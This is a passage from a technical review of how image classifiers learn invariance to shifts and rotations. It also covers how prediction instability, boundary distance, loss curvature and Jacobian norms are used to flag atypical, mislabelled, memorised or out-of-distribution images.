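| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 96.2% | 50.8 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 93.1% | 0.01 |

Augmentation produced almost the same accuracy as shared weights, but the scores for the correct labels varied a great deal. The network had learned separate features for each orientation. Moskalev and colleagues mapped the pixels that mattered most to each decision and rotated these maps back to a common orientation. The maps were identical with shared weights (a similarity of 1.00), but their similarity was 0.17 with augmentation alone.

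The team then gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing. The invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated rapidly, even after a slight change, while the networks with shared weights or the penalty kept a low error. However, the penalty reduced accuracy and made the network less sensitive to input changes of every kind. All the networks were five-layer perceptrons, which have no convolutions, so the experiment supports the general mechanism but does not measure a flip rate for convolutional networks.

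Augmentation also changes the inner layers of convolutional networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, Lin and colleagues found that training with rotations, shifts and rescalings raised the equivariance score of the deeper layers from about 0.45 to about 0.62. A network trained this way retains more of the image's spatial arrangement, at least for images from the same dataset.

Varied data can have a similar effect without deliberate augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) trained convolutional networks to restore fine detail in simulations of turbulent flow, and measured the error in how their output rotated with the input. This error fell as the number of training samples grew, even without artificially rotated samples, and it fell more for flow from the middle of the channel than for flow near the wall. One would expect this difference if the networks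 learn equivariance from the data. Turbulence in mid-channel looks much the same in every direction, so the samples already include rotated versions of most patterns, whereas flow near the wall looks different in different directions.

Training on every conceivable transformation would have drawbacks. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) derive an upper bound on the generalisation gap of a network trained with augmentation. The bound depends on the largest distance an allowed transformation can move an image. When this distance is small, the augmented images stay close to the real ones, but the network can still fit individual training examples too closely. A larger distance reduces this dependence on individual examples, but the network then learns from a distribution that differs from the one it will be used on. Moderate augmentation gives the best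 balance. Azulay and Weiss similarly argue that forcing a network to be invariant on every possible pattern may reduce its accuracy on photographs that follow the photographer's bias.

### Transfer from one class to another

A network might learn from its many pictures of dogs that rotation does not change what an object is, and apply this to a class with only five pictures. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this with Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They made the class sizes very unequal, with 4,828 training images in the largest and five in the smallest. They rotated each image by a random angle in one version of the data, varied the background brightness in another, and thickened or thinned the strokes in a third.

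Each training image received only one such change, so a small class contained few examples of the transformation. The measure of sensitivity was the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the class probabilities p for an image with the probabilities q for a transformed copy:

eKLD = average over images and transformations of Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For all three transformations, it was lowest for the largest classes and rose as the classes got smaller. Sampling images equally often from every class in the later stages of training reduced the divergence, but smaller classes still had higher divergence. This resampling repeats the same few rotated characters and adds no new angles.

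Small classes also contain fewer characters, which could have caused the trend even if invariance did transfer between classes. To check this, Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of original characters, so that large classes differed only in having more transformed copies. The trend remained, so the variety of transformations was the main cause. They partly fixed the problem by training a second model to imitate the brightness or stroke changes found across the whole dataset and applying it to images from the small classes.

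This is stronger evidence than the correlation in ImageNet because Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 random orderings of the classes, so a character that was common in one training set was rare in another. The higher sensitivity of rare classes therefore cannot come from some characters being harder to recognise than others.

In *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) found that how well robustness transfers between classes depends heavily on the transformation. They applied a transformation to the training images of some classes but not others, then tested the network on transformed images from both groups. They studied twelve transformations with AlexNet on photographs of faces, and four with ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

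As more classes appeared transformed in training, accuracy rose on transformed images from the classes left untransformed. The improvement was substantial for blur and for high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail. It was smaller for thinning, which narrows the image of the face, and only a few percentage points for rotations by 90 or 180 degrees. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that blur changes each small region in place, whereas rotation rearranges the parts of an object, so a network has to relate distant parts to each other to handle it.

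When only a few classes appeared transformed during training, the network learned to use the transformation itself as a shortcut for identifying those classes, so its accuracy on their transformed images was close to 100%. It then tended to assign transformed images from other classes to the same few classes. Augmenting only some classes can therefore harm performance on the others.

Zaidi and colleagues did not test shifts. Shifts are geometric transformations, like rotations, but convolutional layers handle them better. The study's results therefore do not show how well stability under one-pixel shifts transfers between classes.

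Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, explain why the transfer of rotations fails. They rotated handwritten digits to eight evenly spaced angles and trained networks on all of them, except that one digit never appeared upright. A simple network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all classified new images at the trained angles well, but their accuracy on the missing upright digits was considerably lower. Using more angles helped, but training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not.

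Their theory treats a network as infinitely wide, which makes training equivalent to classifying an image by its weighted similarity to the training images. To be classified correctly, an upright 5 then has to be more similar to a slightly tilted 5 than to the upright digits of other classes. With eight angles, the nearest 5 in the training set is tilted by 45 degrees, and an upright 3 or 6 may be a closer match. With finer steps, the training set includes a nearly upright 5. Perin and Deny conclude that these networks succeed when test images are close to training examples, and have no mechanism for learning that rotation leaves a digit's identity unchanged. Azulay and Weiss's explanation also depends on the distance to the nearest training images.

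### Cases where learned invariance extends further

Some experiments suggest otherwise. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) tested whether networks can recognise new objects at positions where those objects never appeared in training. Of the many architectures tested, only DenseNet-121 could do this by design. But all could learn to do it, for example by training first on ImageNet, or sometimes on much simpler images shown at every position. Later training on other data could destroy this ability.

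A strict version of partial invariance, in which nothing carries over to unfamiliar objects, is therefore wrong. However, the experiment tests recognition after a large move, and a network can pass that test even if its output changes sharply when the object shifts by one pixel.

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that learned invariance extended beyond the range of the augmentation. They trained small transformers to recognise three-dimensional objects, represented as sets of points, using only small rotations, shifts or rescalings. The networks remained approximately invariant when tested on larger ones. For rotation, this is because attention compares points by multiplying their coordinates and adding up the products, and rotating the whole object can leave these totals unchanged. The architecture therefore makes a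 general rule easy to learn. The study did not include convolutional networks or photographs, and the test objects came from the same categories as the training objects.

In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) prove that an ensemble's average prediction can be exactly invariant on any input, even an unusual one, which seems to contradict partial invariance. An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting weights whose predictions are averaged. The result holds if the networks are infinitely wide and the training set contains every transformed copy of every image.

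The reasoning again relies on similarity to training images. Suppose a new image has similarities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 to the four quarter-turn rotations of a training image. Rotating the new image by a quarter turn only reorders these numbers, to 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. All four rotations have the same label and weight, so their total contribution to the prediction stays the same. This also qualifies Azulay and Weiss's example of the support vector machine, which is fully invariant too if its similarity measure doesn't change when both images shift together and its training set contains every cyclic shift. Ordinary random crops don't include every cyclic shift.

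The proof does not cover individual networks. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a small grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of large ensembles varied under rotation by about 0.8% of a typical energy, and those of individual networks by 82%. They also trained convolutional networks on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, a single network gave 12.8 of the 16 rotated copies of a digit the same label as the original, and an ensemble of 100 networks gave 15.2. Many different networks fit the augmented training set equally well, but their predictions differ on inputs outside it. Averaging cancels much of this difference, while a single network remains only partly invariant.

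### Separating typicality from margin

The main ImageNet result is a correlation, and one of its two weaknesses is that ResNet50 is used to measure typicality and is also one of the networks tested. If its features for an image are weak or erratic, they will match those of the training images poorly, and its prediction may also flip easily, even if the image closely resembles the training images. The curves for VGG16 and InceptionResNetV2 are similar, which mostly answers this objection because neither network was used to compute the typicality score. Azulay and Weiss also cite evidence that this kind of similarity depends little on which network supplies the features.

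The margin is a more serious problem, because the top two scores may already be closer together in unusual images. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, make the link between margins and flips exact. Let s_k be the score of the predicted class, and let Δ be the list of changes that a transformation makes to all the scores. If class j overtakes class k, then s_j + Δ_j ≥ s_k + Δ_k, and therefore:

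margin ≤ s_k − s_j ≤ Δ_j − Δ_k ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the overall size of the changes. A label can flip only if the margin is small compared with the changes in the scores.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a one-pixel shift changes every image's margin by a random amount that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. Images with a margin of 5 would almost never flip, while images with a margin of 0.3 would flip about 27% of the time. The scores are equally sensitive in both groups, but the flip rates span almost the whole range that Azulay and Weiss found between typical and unusual images. The mean absolute change can't show whether margin or sensitivity explains the difference, because it also depends on the margin.

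Kalita and Singh found that, in a similar setting, the margin was the main factor in whether a network's prediction changed. They applied six mild transformations, including a two-degree rotation, blur and faint noise, to images from four datasets. In convolutional networks, the size of the change in the scores had almost no correlation with the margin (−0.02), and most of the images whose predicted class changed had small margins. They did not test one-pixel shifts or measure typicality, so the same may not hold for Azulay and Weiss's images.

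Some evidence suggests that the margin is not the full explanation. Azulay and Weiss repeated their analysis with the network's confidence in place of typicality. More confident predictions were more stable, but confidence seemed to have a weaker effect than typicality. If small margins were the only cause of instability, confidence should have been the better predictor, since it is closely tied to the margin. But this comparison relies on reading two charts by eye. Azulay and Weiss did not check whether typicality still predicts stability among images with equal confidence, and they used one network's confidence to predict the stability of others, whose margins may differ.

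Not all unusual images have small margins. In *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016) tested five early convolutional networks on new photographs of ordinary-looking objects and on photographs of strange ones. VGG-16, for example, had an error rate of 44% on the ordinary objects and 78% on the strange ones. A network sometimes misclassified a strange object with nearly 100% confidence. Saleh and colleagues point out that an image can be atypical in many ways, and that only some of them bring it close to the boundary between two classes.

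Such images could be used to separate the two explanations. An experimenter would measure typicality with a network other than the one being tested, record each image's margin, shift the image by one pixel, and measure how much the margin changes rather than whether the label flips. The experimenter could then compare typical and unusual images within groups of nearly equal margin. If the margins of unusual images still change more, typicality affects stability independently of the initial margin.

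Kalita and Singh used this design to compare correct and incorrect predictions. They sorted images into ten groups by margin and tested whether, within each group, the scores of incorrectly classified images moved further. A randomly chosen correctly classified image moved less than a randomly chosen incorrectly classified one 51.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The missing test would compare typical and atypical images instead, using one-pixel shifts in place of their six changes.

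Even that would be a correlation. A stronger experiment would keep the test photographs fixed and change the training set. One network could train on close-ups of terriers and varied photographs of another breed, and a second network on the reverse, with the same number of images of each breed. The same photograph of a terrier across a garden would then be unusual for the first network and typical for the second. The random class orderings of Zhou and colleagues come close to this design, but their measure, like flip rates, depends on the margin as well as on the change in scores, so the comparison would still need equal margins. If the difference disappeared at equal margins, instability would add little to what we can learn about an input from the network's confidence.

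## Using sensitivity to score single inputs

If networks are less stable on unusual images, an unstable prediction might reveal that an image is unusual, without a search through the training set.

The reverse inference, however, is weaker than the original result. Suppose that 5% of incoming images are unusual, and that a shift flips the label of 30% of these and 1% of the rest. This example is invented, but its flip rates are close to those that Azulay and Weiss measured. An image whose label flips then has a 61% chance of being unusual. An image that keeps its label still has a 3.6% chance, only slightly below the original 5%, because most unusual images also keep their label. A useful score therefore has to record more than whether a single shift flips the label.

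### What an unstable prediction might reveal

Instability could point to any of four conditions:

- The image is atypical, so the training set contains few images like it.
- The network has misclassified the image.
- The image is a training example with a wrong label, or one that the network has memorised. A network has memorised an image if it gives the assigned label only when it has trained on that image.
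- The image comes from another distribution, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network that classifies animals. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution.

These conditions often occur separately. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) asked five people whether a ResNet-101's label was relevant to each ImageNet photograph it had misclassified. All five agreed with the network for 39.8% of the photographs. Accepting any prediction that at least four people supported reduced the error rate from 22.7% to 9.5%. Many photographs contain more than one object, so a picture of an airliner can count as an error when the network labels it "wing", even though the label is reasonable and the picture may be entirely typical.

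### Predicting sensitivity from one backward pass

The direct way to measure an image's sensitivity is to transform it many times and run the network on every copy. *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (Rodner, Simon and colleagues, 2016) estimates the sensitivity from the original image alone. It uses the gradient F, which lists how much one of the network's outputs changes per unit change in each pixel value. A single backward pass, the calculation also used to train networks, gives the whole list.

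For small random noise with standard deviation σ, the variance of the output is approximately:

variance ≈ σ² ‖F‖²

A shift changes each pixel by an amount that depends on how steeply the brightness varies at that point. For random horizontal shifts with a standard deviation of σ pixels, the estimate is:

variance ≈ σ² (Σ_i F_i · slope_i)²

Vertical shifts add a second term of the same form. Suppose, as an invented example, that three pixels have gradients of 0.2, 0.03 and 0.2 and brightness slopes of 0, 10 and 0. With σ = 1, the predicted standard deviation of the output is 0.28 for noise and 0.3 for shifts. If haze reduced the middle slope to 1 without changing the gradients, the prediction for shifts would fall to 0.03, while the prediction for noise would stay at 0.28. The products of gradient and slope can also cancel, and in a network that is exactly invariant to small shifts they add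 up to zero however large the gradients are.

Rodner and colleagues tested the estimates with AlexNet on photographs from a dataset of 200 North American bird species. They perturbed each photograph ten times and compared the actual spread of the outputs with the predicted spread. The correlation was high for small perturbations and lower for strong noise, because the method assumes that the output changes linearly with the input.

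The photographs most sensitive to noise tended to show low-contrast birds, while the most stable often had distinctive colour patterns. Before the noise was added, the network classified the sensitive photographs confidently and the stable ones less so, which suggests that sensitivity does not simply measure low confidence. But contrast is a property of image quality rather than typicality, so this experiment does not show that the score identifies unusual birds.

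### Reading the scores of transformed copies

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, transform the image and use the results to predict whether the classifier is wrong. Their method needs no access to the classifier's weights:

1. Make five copies of the image: one flipped horizontally, one blurred horizontally over three pixels, one in greyscale, one with higher contrast and one with slightly altered brightness (gamma correction).
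2. Run the classifier on the original and the copies, and record its class scores.
3. Sort the classes by their scores for the original, use the same order for every copy, and keep only the top few.
4. Give all these scores to a small second network, the detector, which estimates the probability that the original prediction is wrong.

The detector learns from images that the classifier did not train on, each labeled by whether the classifier predicted its class correctly. The simplest alternative is to flag images whose highest class probability is low. Another is to flag images whose class probabilities change a lot under one transformation, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

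The table gives results for STL-10, a set of 96×96-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Random scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest probability for the original | 0.807 |
| Divergence after a flip | 0.809 |
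| Divergence after conversion to greyscale | 0.708 |
| Detector, original only | 0.813 |
| Detector, original and flipped copy | 0.834 |
| Detector, original and all five copies | 0.846 |

Instability alone did no better than confidence. Combining the two improved the result from 0.813 to 0.846, which shows that the transformed copies carried information that the original image's scores lacked. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where the copies raised the AUROC for detecting errors by an Inception-ResNet-v2 from 0.866 to 0.875.

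This is more encouraging than Kalita and Singh's finding that the size of the score changes barely separated errors from correct predictions with equal margins. The two results are compatible because the detector receives every top score for every copy, not just the size of the change. It could, for example, learn to average the six predictions, which may measure confidence better than any one of them does. So the gain doesn't prove that instability itself identifies errors.

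Bahat and Shakhnarovich also tested the detector on an equal mix of STL-10 photographs and unfamiliar images, which were pictures of house numbers. Using the highest probability to tell the two apart scored 0.818, and a detector trained only on familiar images scored 0.825. Training the detector on a different set of unfamiliar images as well raised its score to 0.898.

In a harder test, the classifier trained on eight of the dataset's ten classes and then received images from all ten. Over ten choices of the two omitted classes, the average AUROC was 0.715 for the highest probability, 0.716 for a detector without transformations and 0.762 for the full method. Nearly all the improvement in this test came from the transformed copies.

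These novelty figures mix two of the four conditions, because Bahat and Shakhnarovich counted familiar images as novel if the classifier got them wrong. In the house-number test, about 22% of the images the detector had to flag were misclassified STL-10 photographs. A detector can therefore score higher on this test by finding more errors, even if it gets no better at recognising unfamiliar images.

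### A stable but wrong prediction

Any score based on instability will miss wrong predictions that are stable. Suppose a network that distinguishes only two dog breeds receives three photographs: a close-up of a terrier, a terrier across a garden, and a mop. A one-pixel shift reduces the margin by 0.5 for each photograph.

| Photograph | Prediction | Margin before and after | Probability before and after | Change |
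|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier, close-up | Terrier (correct) | 5 → 4.5 | 0.993 → 0.989 | 0.004 |
| Terrier across a garden | Terrier (correct) | 0.4 → −0.1 | 0.599 → 0.475 | 0.124 |
| Mop | Terrier (wrong) | 5 → 4.5 | 0.993 → 0.989 | 0.004 |

A rule that flags changes above 0.05 flags only the distant terrier, which the network had classified correctly, and misses the mop. No other threshold would separate the mop from the close-up, because their scores are identical.

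Measuring the margin instead of the probability would help only if the mop's margin were less stable than the margins of the other photographs. If the shift reduced it from 5 to 3, the margin would move four times as far as in the other photographs, but the probability would change by only 0.041 and the rule would still miss the error. If the margin moved by only 0.5, as in the table, no score based on this shift could detect the error, because the network has learned features that mops and terriers share and those features survive the shift.

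### Distance to the decision boundary

Stock and Cisse proposed another score for how well an image represents its class: the number of small, deliberately harmful steps needed to change the network's label. A prototypical image should need many. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, measure the distance itself:

d(x) = minimum of ‖δ‖ over all δ with f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

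Here δ is any change to the pixel values. The definition resembles that of the smallest-transformation scores, but δ does not have to be a shift or a rotation. The more exact search takes 10 to 100 times as long as counting steps.

For small changes, the distance is roughly the margin divided by how fast the margin can fall:

d(x) ≈ m / ‖∇m‖

An image with a margin of 2 and a gradient of size 4 is about 0.5 from the boundary. One with a margin of 6 and a gradient of size 20 is only 0.3 away, although the network is more confident about it. Handwritten 1s show this pattern. Carlini and colleagues found that networks classified them with very high confidence, but that small changes were enough to alter the label.

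They compared boundary distance with four other scores:

- Retraining stability is how little the prediction changes when the network continues training on data without the image.
- Ensemble agreement is how closely many networks of different sizes agree on the image.
- Confidence is the average highest probability across such a group of networks.
- Privacy tolerance is how much protective noise training can include before networks stop classifying the image reliably. The noise prevents a network from learning details of individual examples.

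The five scores correlated strongly overall across MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures). Boundary distance agreed best with retraining stability on the three smaller datasets, and with ensemble agreement and confidence on ImageNet. These correlations are less impressive because the scores are not all independent. Ensemble agreement and confidence both come from groups of networks, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that boundary distance and retraining stability both measure how close an image is to the boundary.

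Human judgements provide an independent check on these scores. In a study with 400 people and more than 100,000 images, participants saw nine images of one class and chose the best or the worst example. Of the digits they chose as worst, 25% were in the bottom tenth by boundary distance, compared with 10% expected by chance. Participants agreed on the worst image 80% of the time but on the best only 27%, so there is no clear human ranking of the most typical images to compare the scores with.

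Disagreements between scores help separate the four conditions. Networks confidently classified some Fashion-MNIST shirts that look like dresses, but these images were close to the boundary and became hard to classify under private training. Carlini and colleagues call such images memorised exceptions, a group that probably includes wrong labels and ambiguous pictures. Handwritten 1s with serifs scored badly only on privacy tolerance and well on the other measures. They are rare but correctly labelled, and networks can learn them as a group. Of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST training images closest to the boundary, about 10% were memorised exceptions.

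Carlini and colleagues tried ranking images by the size of the loss gradient, a measure related to the noise estimate of Rodner and colleagues. They rejected it because the results varied significantly between pretrained networks. A gradient can therefore predict how one network will react to noise and still be a poor measure of how typical an image is.

### Loss curvature and memorisation

A gradient describes the slope of the loss at an image, and curvature describes how quickly that slope changes nearby. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, define input loss curvature using the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives with an entry for every pair of pixel values:

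H_ij = ∂²L / ∂x_i ∂x_j

curvature = tr(H²), the sum of the squares of all entries in H

A photograph has far too many pairs to calculate them all, but random perturbations give an estimate. Let v be a list of random signs, +1 or −1, one for each pixel value. Then:

Hv ≈ [∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)] / h

and the average of ‖Hv‖² over many random lists equals the curvature. For example, if an image had two pixels and H had rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), the squares of its entries would add up to 6. With v = (1, 1), Hv is (3, 1) and its squared length is 10. With v = (1, −1), Hv is (1, 1) and its squared length is 2. The other two sign patterns repeat these values, so the average is 6.

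Garg and colleagues use ten random lists, with h = 0.001 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They repeat the measurement during training and average the results, because curvature on the training images rises and then falls. On CIFAR-100 it peaked around the 20th pass through the data. After that, the network mostly increased its margins, and the softmax probabilities became so close to 0 or 1 that small changes hardly affected the loss.

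A two-class example shows how strong this effect is. If the margin changes linearly with the pixel values and its gradient is g, then:

curvature = [p(1 − p)]² ‖g‖⁴

If two images have equal gradients, the one with a margin of 0.4 has about 1,300 times the curvature of the one with a margin of 5. A single measurement on a finished network can therefore give the mop a low score, just as the change in probability did.

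Garg and colleagues tested the link between curvature and memorisation by comparing their curvature scores with the memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang published in 2020. Feldman and Zhang had trained thousands of networks, with and without particular images, to calculate their scores, while the curvature scores required only one network. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.82 for CIFAR-100 and 0.72 for ImageNet. For the most memorised images, it was 0.90 and 0.87, respectively.

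These numbers are less precise than they look, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) are in opposite order, but their cosine similarity is 0.71. The figures for the most memorised images are especially hard to interpret, because the memorisation scores in that group are all high. A rank correlation would have been a better test.

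The experiment with wrong labels is stronger evidence. Garg and colleagues changed the labels of randomly chosen training images and measured how well each score found those images. Confident Learning is an established method for finding label errors. The values are AUROC.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Low confidence | Confident Learning | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.994 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
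| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.842 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.815 | 0.934 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.850 | 0.831 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.834 | 0.846 | 0.843 |

Curvature clearly did best when wrong labels were rare, but Confident Learning was slightly ahead on the two CIFAR datasets when 10% of labels were wrong. In a network trained on ImageNet without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 45 of the 100 training images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicated pairs with conflicting labels. A photograph in such a pair can be typical, so high curvature is not a reliable sign that an image is unusual.

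Curvature in this form is mainly useful for checking training data. A new image has no label for calculating the loss, and averaging curvature over training requires earlier versions of the network.

### What the theory guarantees

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, try to explain the connection. They define the memorisation of training image i as:

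mem(i) = P(assigned label, trained with i) − P(assigned label, trained without i)

If networks give the assigned label 95% of the time when they have trained on the image and 20% of the time when they haven't, its memorisation score is 0.75. For a loss between 0 and L, their theorem states that, with high probability:

|mem(i)| ≤ (expected curvature at i) / L + c

The curvature here is that of networks trained without image i. The constant c is the same for every image and depends on how stable the training procedure is, how well it generalises and how biased the model is.

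The theorem gives only an upper limit on memorisation, so low curvature can rule out strong memorisation if the constant c is small, but high curvature doesn't imply memorisation. The constant is likely to be large, because it contains error terms multiplied by the number of training images. With the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, the generalisation term alone is about 200,000 times the permitted error divided by L. Unless that error is tiny, the limit exceeds 1 and is uninformative, because a difference between two probabilities can't be more than 1.

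The theorem and the experiments also use different quantities. The theorem uses tr(H), the sum of the eigenvalues, while the experiments estimate tr(H²), the sum of their squares. Ravikumar and colleagues treat the two as proportional, but if the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, tr(H) is 0 and tr(H²) is 8.

Their experiments, with 1,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 100 for ImageNet, found a roughly linear relation between memorisation score and curvature. But they sorted the images into 50 groups by memorisation score and plotted only the highest curvature in each group. Plotting the maximum suits a test of an upper limit, but it hides how widely curvature varies among images that networks memorise equally. The plot is therefore weak evidence of how well curvature predicts the memorisation of a single image.

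In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in a different kind of network, the diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise and sometimes reproduces its training images. They trained models on small sets of ImageNet photographs and faces, generated 10,000 images from each, and counted the copies.

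Average curvature over the training set rose with the share of generated images that were copies. Curvature on validation images began to differ from training curvature at about the point when copying accelerated. Once memorisation was heavy, every training image appeared among the outputs, some much more often than others, but an individual image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it.

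Curvature still carried some information about individual images. When copying began, the images the model reproduced had higher curvature than the rest. Sule and colleagues also retrained two models without ten of their most memorised images. In the new models, those images' curvature roughly followed the effect of leaving them out, until the models overfitted heavily.

The result shows that a measure can track a model's average behaviour and still fail to rank its training images. It does not contradict the findings on classifiers, because copy counts differ from the memorisation scores that Garg and colleagues used, and diffusion models have no class labels or margins.

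### Comparison with standard detectors

Detecting inputs from another distribution is the best-studied of the four tasks, and it has strong competing methods. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that confidence falls further on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones when pixel values change slightly. Their method, PRO, starts with an ordinary confidence score g and searches for the lowest value nearby:

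g*(x) = minimum of g(x + δ), where no pixel value changes by more than ε

The method follows the gradient for several steps and keeps the lowest score it finds. The table shows the average AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against six unfamiliar datasets. Generalised entropy is a confidence score calculated from several of the highest class probabilities.

| Score | Ordinary network | Network trained for robustness |
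|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.898 | 0.916 |
| Highest probability with PRO | 0.901 | 0.916 |
| Generalised entropy | 0.903 | 0.921 |
| Generalised entropy with PRO | 0.918 | 0.950 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.922 | 0.933 |

In the ordinary network, the best of these scores was the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, which is similar to Azulay and Weiss's measure of typicality. PRO performed nearly as well without using any training data, and performed better in the robust network. AUROC understates how much PRO improves the highest-probability score. At a true positive rate of 95%, PRO reduced that score's false positive rate from 37.2% to 31.4% in the ordinary network.

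The advantage shrank with more classes. On CIFAR-100, PRO hardly changed the AUROC of generalised entropy. On ImageNet, methods that clip or rescale a network's internal activations did best. Chen and colleagues found that the scores of familiar images became less stable as the number of classes grew, which makes them harder to distinguish from those of unfamiliar images.

Everyday transformations have given less consistent results than this search. Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues (*TTA-OOD*, 2024) trained networks on healthy landmarks in endoscopy images and used standard detectors to flag signs of disease. Flipping the test images horizontally and vertically raised the AUROC of one detector, ViM, from 0.897 to 0.904 in a ResNet-18, but lowered it from 0.937 to 0.928 in a vision transformer. Their procedure scores the transformed image by itself instead of comparing it with the original,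 so it tests instability only indirectly.

Perturbing the network instead of the image has also given disappointing results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a detector that randomly disables attention heads, the parts of a transformer that exchange information between positions, and records how the internal representation changes. It reports a negative result for inputs close to the training distribution. It also attributes an earlier failure of such detectors to a benchmark that wrongly counted a class as unfamiliar when the detector's reference data included examples of it.

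The choice of detector depends on the task as well as the network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many standard scores on four image datasets. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at finding misclassified images. For detecting unfamiliar images with convolutional networks, margin-based scores did best when the images were similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less similar.

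Even a good detector reveals little about why it flagged an image. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) plotted the scores of several standard detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The scores for each kind of unfamiliar input were clearly separate from those for familiar images, but the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar input overlapped heavily. When classifiers had to identify the kind of input from these scores, their accuracy dropped markedly.

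## Sensitivity to noise and test error

Researchers can use sensitivity scores for single inputs to compare images within one network, and average the scores over many images to compare networks. They have used these averages to study whether less sensitive networks also make fewer errors on new photographs. Most of this work uses faint random noise instead of shifts, because a single matrix then describes the network's response.

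### The Jacobian norm

This matrix is the input-output Jacobian J. It has a row for each class and a column for each pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which one class probability changes with one pixel value:

J_ij = ∂p_i / ∂x_j

Adding faint noise ε to an image changes the probabilities by approximately Jε. Suppose the noise in each pixel value is independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared size of the change is then:

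E‖Jε‖² = Σ_i E(Σ_j J_ij ε_j)²

= Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k J_ij J_ik E(ε_j ε_k)

= σ² Σ_i Σ_j J_ij² = σ² ‖J‖_F²

The last line follows because E(ε_j ε_k) is σ² when j and k index the same pixel value and zero otherwise. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J.

A hypothetical network with two pixel values and two classes might have a Jacobian with rows (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.3, 0.4). Each column sums to zero because the two probabilities sum to 1. The squared entries sum to 0.5, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 should give an expected squared change in the output of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

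As a check, suppose each pixel value rises or falls by exactly 0.1, with equal chances. If both move in the same direction, each probability changes by 0.01, and the squared changes sum to 0.0002. If they move in opposite directions, each probability changes by 0.07, and the squared changes sum to 0.0098. The average of the two sums is 0.005, which matches the formula, although the second sum is 49 times larger than the first.

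*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) averages this norm over test images to get one number per network. The calculation requires no labels. Newer papers such as *On residual network depth* (2025) use the average squared norm and call it geometric complexity.

Novak and colleagues' second measure counts linear regions. Each ReLU is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as none of them switches, the class scores are a linear function of the pixel values, so images with the same on-off pattern form a region in which the network is linear. They follow a path through 28 horizontally shifted copies of an image and count the switches, or transitions, along the way. The Jacobian norm measures how steep the function is within a region, while the number of transitions measures how often the slope changes along the path.

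### Near and far from the training data

To see how sensitivity depends on the input, Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer ReLU network on the MNIST digits 128 times, measured its sensitivity along ellipses through the space of possible images, and averaged the results. Some ellipses were random and almost certainly passed nowhere near a digit. Others passed through three training images, either of the same digit or of three different digits, with blends of these images in between.

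The Jacobian norm stayed roughly constant along the random ellipses, but along the ellipses through training images it dropped sharply near each image. Blends of different digits were less stable than blends of the same digit, which look more like real digits. Transitions followed the same pattern.

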